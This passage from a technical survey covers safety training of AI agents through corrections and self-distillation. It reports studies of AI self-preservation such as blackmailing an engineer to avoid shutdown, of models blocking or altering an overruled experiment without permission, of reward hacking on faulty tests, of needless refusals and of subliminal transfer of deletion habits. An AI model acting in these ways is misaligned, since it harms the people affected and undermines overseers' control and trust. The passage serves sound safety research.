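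The advantage over trajectory-level DPO is much clearer. Even without the preliminary fine-tuning, DPO on step-level pairs had eight safe successes in 32, while DPO on whole trajectories had none. On the peach task, the actor trained on whole trajectories put the peach on the dirty plate and declared the task finished. The fine-tuned actor wiped the plate and closed the fridge but then kept placing the peach until the episode ended, while the SafeBranch actor did everything correctly.

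However, this comparison also changes the source of the actions. The trajectory-level pairs came from the actor's own attempts, and the untrained actor rarely completed a task safely. The step-level pairs contained actions that GPT-4o had guided. Fine-tuning on those actions alone achieved seven of SafeBranch's nine successes, which suggests that most of the gain came from the corrections themselves.

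Removing the feedback from the training input also helped. When Lee and colleagues left it in, safe success fell to 0.138 for SafeBranch and to zero for fine-tuning alone. In one example, an actor trained with the feedback left in explained its choice by citing guidance that was no longer in its input.

GPT-4o checking every step at run time achieved 13 safe successes in 32, so training recovered only part of the benefit of a live critic. The trained actor needs no GPT-4o calls at run time. Building its training data took 1,875 calls, as many as a live critic would make over about 235 episodes.

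### Situations without a way back

SafeBranch relies on a simulator that can restore an earlier state and on safety rules written for each task. Lee and colleagues had neither for their second test, on SafetyALFRED. They worked from recorded trajectories, gave the actor a hint naming the type of hazard, and kept its answer only if it matched the benchmark's known safe action. Of 736 hazardous moments, 367 produced a usable pair. After training on such pairs, the share of hazards handled correctly rose from 0.274 to 0.438. Property damage improved most, from 0.034 to 0.428. The method produced no pairs for food spoilage, and accuracy there stayed at 0.079. The experiment shows that training on step-level pairs can help in another environment, but much of the judging depended on already knowing the safe action.

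For irreversible hazards, Lee and colleagues recommend using simulation or stopping the action before it runs. In the disk example, neither method would supply a rule that `old_data` matters to the user, whereas the benchmark supplied such rules for the household tasks.

### Who should write the preferred action

In Li, Zeng and colleagues' Critical Step Optimization (CSO), a stronger model writes the preferred action. The 8-billion-parameter policy attempts a task and fails. For each step of the failed attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternatives and scores them alongside the original action. Where the original scores low and an alternative scores high, the policy continues from the alternative until the task ends. CSO pairs the alternative with the original action only if the final answer is correct.

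The last check ensures that the policy can make use of the better action, because even a very good step is a poor training target if the policy cannot follow it up. On 103 research questions that require web searches and other tools, CSO reached 49.5%, a relative improvement of 37% over the fine-tuned starting model. DPO on every step, with the same scoring model but no outcome check, scored at least five points lower. CSO was also more selective about steps, so the outcome check may not explain the whole difference.

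*Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes its preferred actions from expert trajectories. For each expert step, the developer samples four actions from the student and uses the wrong ones as rejected actions. The method discards any sample that makes the same decision as the expert, even if the formatting differs, so that the student doesn't learn to prefer one format over another.

| Method | Who finds the fault | Who writes the preferred action | Who accepts it | Which model is trained |
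|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (SafeBranch) | Simulator rules; GPT-4o locates the step where needed | The actor, after feedback from GPT-4o | GPT-4o, then the researchers | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| Li and colleagues (CSO) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in failed attempts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A check of the final answer | An 8B agent |
| *Agentic-DPO* | Nobody; the student's action differs from the expert's | The expert | Nobody; the expert counts as right | The student |

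A stronger author seems the obvious choice, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found the opposite for the safety of chat models. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and varying who wrote the replies. In the self-written condition, the model wrote several replies and a separate reward model picked the best and worst. In another condition, GPT-4o's reply was always the preferred one and the model's own reply the rejected one. In a third, the reward model chose from the replies of 11 models, including GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each trained model answered in a way GPT-4o rated as fully harmful:

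| Model | Self-written | GPT-4o preferred | Pool of 11 models | Human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 53 | 25 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 56 | 30 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3 | 52 | 5 | 25 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27 | 66 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29 | 66 | 39 | 41 |

Self-written pairs gave the lowest rate for every model. Each model's average score on general tests of knowledge and reasoning varied by no more than two percentage points between conditions, so the effect seems specific to safety.

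Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to how easily a model can tell the two replies in a pair apart. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred replies, the training loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected replies almost perfectly. The model can fit such pairs by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning what makes a reply safe. When both replies come from the same model, style is less useful for telling them apart. Pairs that were too hard to separate also worked less well, presumably because the two replies barely differed in safety.

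The researchers could not identify the giveaway features. They tested three candidates on pairs of human-chosen and self-written replies, for which the attack success rate was 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the lengths, 60% when they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% when they matched the relevance. The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on a correlation between separability and safety.

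The comparison with GPT-4o also has a confound. The reward model chose both replies in each self-written pair, whereas GPT-4o's replies were counted as better without any check. The pool of 11 models is a fairer comparison because the reward model chose those replies too, and there the gap is much smaller, at 2 to 15 points. On a cruder measure based on keywords in the replies, the pool did as well as or better than self-written pairs for all six models. The evidence against automatically preferring a stronger model's reply is therefore better than the evidence for using only the model's own.

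For agents, CSO shows that a stronger model's actions can raise task success, at least when followed by a check of the outcome. Neither group compared different authors on the safety of an agent's actions. A tool command leaves less room for style than a chat reply, but the reasoning around it can still reveal the author. Shortcuts can remain even when both actions in a pair have the same author. In SafeBranch's fan example, the reasoning for the preferred action includes the phrase "necessary for safety", while the reasoning for the rejected one doesn't mention safety. An actor could lower the loss partly by learning to write such phrases. Developers can reduce this risk by computing the loss on the command alone, or by checking whether a classifier can tell preferred from rejected actions using only the reasoning text.

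### Training a guard on alternative endings

The same kind of data can train a separate guard model that checks the agent's actions. In Zheng, Li and colleagues' *StepGuard* (2026), the language model GLM-5.1 writes a trajectory with one planned unsafe action, keeps everything before that action, and regenerates the rest in two ways. In the "Refuse" ending, the agent declines the risky action. In the "Aware" ending, it recognises the risk and continues by a safer route, like the agent that lists the contents of `old_data`. GLM-5.1 also writes harmless trajectories with the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

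Zheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on this data and left the agent unchanged. After fine-tuning, the guard recognised 91.1% of unsafe actions but only 69.3% of safe ones, so it would have blocked many harmless commands. Further training with reinforcement learning, which gave more weight to whichever class the guard judged less accurately, changed these figures to 86.4% and 78.4%.

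On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, the guard cut the attack success rate from 25.1% to 1.2% without reducing the agent's usefulness. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

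## Correcting under extra instructions that are removed before training

Most of the cues so far arrive after the agent has proposed something unsafe. A developer can also add an instruction to the input before the agent answers. In the disk example, the instruction might be "Before deleting anything, find out what you would lose." The agent then lists the contents of `old_data`, and the developer removes the instruction before fine-tuning on that command. The same instruction can apply to thousands of situations, so it rarely reveals facts about a particular folder, whereas a simulator's report often does.

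This is a form of *self-distillation*, which means training a model to match its own outputs or probabilities under a more informative input. Let $I$ be the instruction, $x$ the original input and $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of the model that writes the answers $y$. The average fine-tuning loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid I,x)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = H\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid I,x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

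The first term, $H$, is the entropy (the variety) of the written answers, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Perfect training would therefore make the model behave the same without the instruction as it did with it. If the agent lists the folder in 5% of attempts normally and in 90% with the instruction, training pushes the 5% towards 90%. The model also learns any other effects the instruction had on its answers, including ones the developer didn't want.

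If the model trained on unfiltered samples of its ordinary answers, it would have nothing to absorb. The average gradient at the start of training would be

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0,$$

because probabilities always sum to one. Only the instruction and the filter can move the model in a consistent direction.

A filter alone could select the same commands from more samples, but the agent's reasons for them might differ. Without the instruction, an agent might list the folder just to find the largest subfolder to delete first, and a judge that sees only the command would accept it.

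### Anthropic's honeypots

Anthropic has tested how much such differences matter for a more serious failure than careless deletion. In fictional workplace scenarios, models from several companies sometimes took harmful steps to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report how they reduced this behaviour in Claude. Their main measure is the average rate of misconduct in three "honeypot" evaluations, which tempt the agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

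The researchers attribute the misbehavior to a gap in the earlier training. Most of the data that taught the Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless consisted of chats without tools. The researchers suspect that when this training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about hostile AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

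The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the honeypots, collected responses and fine-tuned on the acceptable ones. These were the results for Sonnet 4:

| Training data | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which a judge model found no misconduct | 15% |
| Transcripts selected by preference-model score | Worse than with the judge model |
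| Transcripts written under the best added instruction, then judged | About 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |

The drop from 22% to 15% is surprisingly small, given that every transcript showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Based on the algebra above, this could be because Sonnet 4 already behaved well in most of the training scenarios, so filtering out the rest changed the distribution only slightly.

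Anthropic normally uses the preference model in reinforcement learning to score responses by how well they match human preferences. Kutasov and colleagues believe that it did badly here because, like Claude at the time, it was poorly calibrated on appropriate behaviour in such scenarios. A known problem with using a model as a judge is that it can miss errors it shares with the model it scores.

The added instructions went into the *system prompt*, the part of the input where a developer sets general rules. The appendix lists seven that encourage good conduct, such as honesty, transparency and deference to humans. The most successful, "Conglomerate", combines several of them. It describes an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception and speaks out against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans.

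Two published excerpts illustrate the effect. In the first, written without an added instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged boats learns that staff want it to sabotage a rival system. It declines, but most of its reasoning is about its goals and the rival's faults. In the second, written under Conglomerate, an assistant considers falsifying performance data, works through its obligations and decides to object openly to the flawed metric. A judge that checks only for misconduct would accept both responses.

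The second assistant also writes, "I am explicitly opposed to deception", which closely echoes the deleted instruction. Because the training input no longer contains that instruction, the sentence becomes a statement about the model's own character. In SafeBranch, it was a sign of a flaw when an actor cited absent guidance, because the guidance concerned a particular scene. Here, the instruction expresses a general attitude that the developer wants the model to adopt.

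Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of admirable reasoning teach more than examples of good behaviour alone. By reasoning they mean the explanation in the visible response, since extended thinking was switched off in this data. Their conclusion fits the results, but the transcripts written under instructions may also differ in other ways, such as tone or the steps the agent takes. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best instruction using the same three evaluations they report, which would slightly inflate its score.

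### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Even a rate of 1% says little about other situations when the training scenarios resemble the test. The researchers therefore built a second dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. They produced it in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user asks for help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes.
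3. Have Claude draft the user's message and the system prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve them.
5. Sample a response under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show a new instance of Claude the whole conversation together with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section better.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. The current limit is 10%. Claude declines to name a new limit and suggests that the defences take easily reversible measures automatically but require human approval for serious ones. The conversation involves no tools and no threat to Claude.

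Training on 3 million tokens of this data gave a misalignment rate of about 1%, matching the result of the 85-million-token honeypot set. The final rewrite mattered most. Without it, the rate was 19%, while leaving out step 4 gave 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Kutasov and colleagues say the rewrite reduced misalignment 19-fold, but this ratio would halve if the true rate with the rewrite were 2%.

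The 19% result also fits poorly with the simplest account of added instructions. The responses from step 5 came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution, yet training on them left Sonnet 4 close to its original 22%. An instruction was enough when the training scenarios resembled the test, but not when the training data was conversations about other people's problems. Perhaps, though the experiment doesn't test this, good conduct carried over directly between similar scenarios, whereas the model had to learn general principles from the advice, which therefore needed better explanations.

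Sonnet 4 wrote this dataset because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct. Sonnet 4 was also the model being trained, so the method is self-correction in a fairly strict sense, although people wrote the constitution and Anthropic chose the problem. The rewrite resembles the revision step in Constitutional AI but uses a longer standard and a fresh context. The six steps don't include a final check by a judge.

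The same study also tested training the model on documents before any such conversations. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Haiku-class model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training also helped, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

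### When the test resembles the training data

An agent can do well on a honeypot by recognising the typical setup of emails, a looming shutdown and a compromising secret, and behaving well whenever it appears. Similarly, in the disk example, an agent that trains on thousands of folders called "old" may learn to inspect such folders first and pass a test with a hundred more of them, while still overwriting databases without a backup. The score then improves much more than the agent's behaviour, and the developer loses a warning sign.

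Kutasov and colleagues found evidence of this. Training on the honeypot-like scenarios lowered the honeypot rates but did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated audit. The model trained with the advice data scored best overall on an older version of that audit. Among the released models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on the honeypot-like data. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

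Training data that is very different from the test makes the score more believable but doesn't remove the problem. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original agentic misalignment evaluations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then placed it in a new scenario, in which a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on welfare grounds and the project lead overrules it. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5. These models told the team what they had done, and no Claude model secretly sabotaged the experiment.

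Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenario partly against Opus 4.5, so these figures don't estimate ordinary behaviour. There were also too few runs to rank the models, and intervening openly without authorisation is a milder failure than blackmail. Still, the result supports Kutasov and colleagues' own caveat that their tests cannot rule out harmful actions in other scenarios. Anthropic wrote the training data, ran the evaluations and chose the three main honeypots, so the fall from 22% to 1% is strong evidence about those scenarios but much weaker evidence about agents in general.

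### Refusals in the model's own words

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses added instructions with open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. These models can lose some of their earlier safety training when developers train them further on mathematics and code. For harmful requests, the model answers under an added instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." For harmless requests, it answers normally. A separate model, Llama-Guard-3, removes answers it classifies as unsafe, and the original model then trains on the rest without the instruction.

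The table shows percentages before and after training. The HarmBench test contains harmful requests, XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the last column averages four mathematics and science tests.

| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Refusals on XSTest | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 68.4 → 40.4 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.7 → 28.7 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 64.9 → 64.4 |
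| Qwen3 4B | 38.2 → 9.6 | 0.8 → 2.8 | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.1 → 9.1 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 52.3 → 27.1 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 67.7 → 67.6 |

Safety improved considerably with little loss of reasoning ability. Needless refusals rose slightly for all five models. The rise was probably small because the harmless requests in the training data had normal answers. Methods that relied on a stronger teacher often reduced reasoning ability more. One of these methods, STAR-1, made the DeepSeek 8B model safer than ThinkSafe did, but lowered its reasoning average to 64.5%.

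Lee, Park and colleagues give a mathematical reason for preferring the model's own answers. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the original model's answers that the filter accepts, and $p^+$ the distribution of those accepted answers. For any set of training answers $r$ that the filter accepts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Any such data moves the model by at least $-\log\alpha$, which is 0.1 if the filter accepts 90% of answers and 3.0 if it accepts 5%. The model's own accepted answers add nothing to this minimum, whereas a teacher's answers usually do. An added instruction also shifts the answers, so on harmful requests ThinkSafe stays closer to the original model than a teacher would only if that shift is small. The theorem concerns closeness to the original model, which isn't a virtue in the places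 where that model was unsafe.

To measure the instruction's contribution, the researchers also trained on filtered answers written without it. For Qwen3 8B, the average of four safety scores, where lower is better, was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on this data, and 4.5% with ThinkSafe. But the comparison favours the instruction, because the data written without it included a request only if all five sampled answers were safe. A request that the model answered safely half the time had a 3% chance of being included, so the data consisted mostly of requests the model already handled well.

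Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and graded three of the four safety tests, so its errors could inflate the results, as GPT-4o's could in AutoSafe. The instruction also states that the request is harmful, and recognizing this is the hardest part of the task. This works for a dataset with such labels, but nobody has labelled `old_data` as important. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses ThinkSafe as the reference for a finer task, in which the model should refuse one part of a topic and still answer the rest. All of ThinkSafe's tests were single requests without tools.

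Another version of self-distillation uses no fixed dataset. The model answers without the instruction, and at each step a frozen copy given the instruction supplies a target probability for every possible next token. This keeps the data on-policy. On Qwen3 0.6B, this version had a similar safety average to ThinkSafe (28.9% against 29.7%) and slightly better reasoning, but it took 37 hours, compared with about three for ThinkSafe.

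| Method | Who finds the fault | Who writes the new response | Who accepts it | Which model is trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, honeypots | Nobody; every scenario contains a temptation | Claude, under an added instruction | A judge model | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | Claude Sonnet 4, before the rewrite | Claude Sonnet 4 | Nobody after the rewrite | Claude Sonnet 4 |
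| Lee, Park and colleagues (ThinkSafe) | Labels in the dataset | The model itself, under an added instruction | Llama-Guard-3 | Open models of 0.6B to 8B |

### Good answers from a bad instruction

Kutasov and colleagues found that transcripts with equally acceptable actions can have very different effects on the model trained on them. This helped in their case because the instruction encouraged good conduct. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) shows the same effect with a harmful instruction.

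The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini small programming problems along with a few tests, one of which expected a wrong result. The model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it, which the researchers counted as a hack. When told to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only those without hacks, and checked many by hand, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned the same model on these examples.

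After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind, although it had never trained on a hack. When the researchers left the instruction in the training input, the same examples reduced hacking.

The written reasoning is probably the explanation. In one example, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, and a faulty test lists 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning includes the option of adding a special case for that test, but the final program is correct. Half of the examples mention the tests, and 32% contain a stated intention to pass them. Deleting the instruction makes such thoughts look like the model's own idea, and training makes them more likely. More frequent reasoning about special cases may then lead the model to write more of them.

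Commenters on the post objected that the judge might have missed some hacks. The researchers had removed two or three such cases by hand, and had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Commenters also objected that filtering might remove the problems where the model naturally hacks, leaving only those where it talks about hacking without doing it. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this risk, because a problem with an 80% hack rate would still yield at least one honest answer about nine times in ten. Several commenters asked for a version that trains on the program without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be informative but had not run it.

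The result also depends on how the model behaves before training. The same 146 examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. All three models still hacked more often than they did when trained with the instruction left in. Azarbal and colleagues think the effect almost certainly doesn't explain reward hacking in leading models.

They call the change of instruction between sampling and training *recontextualisation*. Developers can change it in either direction:

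| Study | Instruction when the model writes | Instruction in the training input | Effect without an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Encourages good conduct | None | Less misconduct |
| Azarbal and colleagues | Encourages hacking | None | More hacking in GPT-4o-mini |
| Azarbal and colleagues, comparison | Encourages hacking | The same | Less hacking in GPT-4o-mini |

Adding a bad instruction only during training can also be useful. In *inoculation prompting*, a technique from Anthropic's fellows program, the training input requests the unwanted behaviour that the examples contain. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to the request and avoid it when nobody asks for it. Kutasov and colleagues describe a variant that pairs examples of good behaviour with a "Ruthless" instruction to stop at nothing. They reason that training on good responses to such an instruction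 lowers the misconduct rate more than training on good responses without it.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* suggests that inoculation may look more effective than it is. A model might tie what it learned to the presence of any added prompt, even an irrelevant one, and show less of it when the prompt is missing. Deleting the instruction before training avoids this problem, because the training input then looks like the input in deployment.

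A developer could respond to the hacking result by training on commands alone, but ThinkSafe suggests that this can make a model less safe. When Lee, Park and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals, the safety average of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%, though the smallest Qwen model improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. It may be better to have the judge read the reasoning and reject corrections in which the agent seriously considered the unsafe action for the wrong reasons. The right threshold for rejection is unclear, since a good correction often has to mention the danger.

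### Traits that leave no visible trace

Reading the reasoning would not be enough if a response could carry a tendency without mentioning it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B. In the design, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model is given an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains on the numbers and sometimes develops a preference for cats. The student never sees the instruction, so the set-up is the same as correcting under an instruction that is removed before training, except that the text is unrelated to the trait.

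*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced subliminal learning, but found that the size of the effect depends on the trait, the task and the model, with no effect in Ministral. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a direction in the teacher's internal activations. Pushing the teacher along this direction while it wrote numbers made the student answer "cat" about 20 times as often as the untrained model did, and removing the direction prevented the transfer.

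*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Even if this is right, the concern still applies to the many developers who use LoRA, including the ThinkSafe researchers.

Rewriting a response does not necessarily remove the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students were trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it. The trait can also change during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often picked up related traits, so a developer who tests only for the original trait may miss the transfer.

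Most of the evidence comes from a teacher and student that share a base model, as they always do when a model corrects itself. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge can also pass a preference to the student through its scores alone, but did not detect transfer when the judge was built on a different base model. This is another reason to use a judge from a different model family.

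*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested a habit of deleting, which matters directly for the disk example. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a strong form of this habit by fine-tuning it on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "remove" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

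They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action such as archiving. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. In a second test, the tools actually ran and the agent could investigate before acting:

| Student | Destructive action first | Something destroyed by the end |
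|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Llama 8B) | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Taught by a model trained on random harmless tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Taught by a model trained to use reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Taught by the deleting model | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The two control students are important because part of the 35.5% was unrelated to deletion. All the teachers wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and their students copied this. On the ambiguous tasks, even the harmless teacher's student acted destructively in 16.4% of trials. When agents could investigate before acting, only the deleting teacher's student differed much from the untrained model.

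The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs with the same design gave destructive rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% on the ambiguous tasks. In a more realistic test on 26 shell tasks from TerminalBench, the student requested the most permissive file access first in only two, which could be chance.

It is also unclear how the habit transfers. A second model checked 1,200 plans for any hint of destruction and removed only one, and the transfer did not fall. Dang and colleagues suspect that the original filter itself may carry information, because it removed 39% to 84% of the teacher's plans and so changed which tasks remained. But in larger models the filter kept most of the plans, and the habit still transferred.

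Unlike this student, a model that corrects itself already has the habits it used to write the data. Training it on its ordinary answers would on average leave those habits unchanged, because the gradient is zero, as shown above. The risk is that the instruction or the filter adds something new, or that a developer later trains a fresh model on the same transcripts.

Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks, because inspecting the data isn't enough. When the prompt explicitly forbade destruction, nearly all of the students obeyed in at least 97% of trials, so a developer who tested only such prompts would have found almost nothing wrong.

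## Learning from the outcomes of the model's own alternatives

When a model criticises its own action, it usually has only the facts that led it to choose that action. Running the action provides new facts. A developer can have the model try several actions from the same situation, record what each one did, and use the results to train it.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues start with recordings of an expert and add four steps:

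1. In each recorded situation, the policy proposes alternatives to the expert's action, usually two or three.
2. The environment executes the expert's action and each alternative, and the researchers record the results.
3. The same model reads all the actions and results and explains why the expert's action was the better choice.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model to write the explanation and then the expert's action, given only the original situation.

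In the shopping example, the budget is $20. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, and the policy's alternative is a red one for $30. The explanation is that the red shirt matches the colour preference but costs too much, while the blue one meets both requirements. A model trained on this text may learn to check the budget, which is useful for other purchases too.

The expert's action is always the target, and the alternatives are used only for contrast. The prompt in step 3 includes the expert's action and a request to justify it, so nobody judges whether the expert was right. If the expert had deleted `old_data`, the model would have written reasons for deleting it.

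The recorded results can also make a worse action look better, because they cover only the state immediately after each action. Deleting `old_data` looks better than listing its contents because it frees disk space and returns no error, but the damage appears only later, when someone needs the files.

### Gains over copying the expert

Zhang and colleagues tested a second use of the same results, which they call *implicit world modelling*. The policy first learns to predict what each action leads to, for example that clicking "Buy Now" brings up a thank-you page, and then trains on the expert's actions as usual.

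The experiments compared both methods with plain imitation of the expert, using three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the models. All figures are success rates in per cent, except for web search, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Imitation alone | Gain from predicting results | Gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
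| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 78.1–80.5 | 4.7–5.5 | 3.9–7.8 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks in text) | 51.6–54.7 | 2.3–5.5 | 3.9–13.3 |
| TravelPlanner | 16.7–19.4 | 5.5–8.9 | 12.8–15.0 |
| BFCLv3 (sequences of tool calls) | 16.0–26.7 | 2.6–4.0 | 4.0–8.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 24.3–35.9 | 1.8–4.9 | 4.4–5.8 |
| SearchQA (web search) | 38.0–41.0 | 0.9–3.3 | 0.6–2.1 |
| WebShop | 41.8–51.6 | 4.6–18.4 | 10.6–10.9 |
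| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.2–6.1 | 2.4–3.6 | 1.2–3.6 |

Explanations helped most in travel planning, where a plan has to satisfy many constraints. In WebShop, either method using an eighth of the expert recordings beat imitation of the full set. The advantage also lasted through later reinforcement learning. After that training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 89.8% in WebShop if it had trained on explanations and 80.5% if it had only imitated the expert.

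The researchers also had the model explain the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results. Training on these explanations lowered the Llama model's score in WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0%, whereas training on explanations based on executed alternatives raised it to 58.2%. In ALFWorld, the score fell from 80.5% to 74.2% with the first kind of explanation and rose to 85.2% with the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to invented facts in the untested explanations. This is plausible, but the comparison removes the alternatives as well as their results. Showing the model the alternatives but having it only imagine their results would show how much of the gain comes from running them.

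Training on preference pairs from the same material worked less well. With the expert's action as the preferred output and the alternatives as the rejected ones, DPO reached 53.1% in WebShop and 82.8% in ALFWorld at its best checkpoints, before training collapsed. One possible reason is that an alternative isn't necessarily wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations worked best with two to four alternatives, partly because larger sets sometimes included other actions that would also have led to success.

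### One model as teacher and student

Early experience needs an expert to supply the right action. If the environment returns an error message or a critique, the model may be able to work out the right action itself. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called SDPO. The model answers a question $x$ with a text $y$, and the environment returns feedback $c$. The same model, given both $x$ and $c$, then acts as a teacher for the model without $c$.

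The teacher doesn't write a new answer but gives its own probabilities for each next token of the student's, as in the on-policy alternative to ThinkSafe. Training reduces the divergence

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x, c, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and the bar means that this step of training leaves the teacher unchanged. Any token the teacher considers more likely than the student did becomes more probable, and the others become less so. In one example, the student writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher disagrees with the student mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

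A simpler alternative, used by most of the methods so far, is to fine-tune the student on full answers written by the teacher. These give the student good text to copy, but because the teacher writes them from the first word, they may never contain the student's usual mistake. SDPO corrects the student's own text at the point where it goes wrong, much as DAgger has the expert label situations that the learner reached.

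Hübotter and colleagues compared the two approaches on 131 programming problems with Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Programming problems solved | Average on four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers | 42.7% | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4 |

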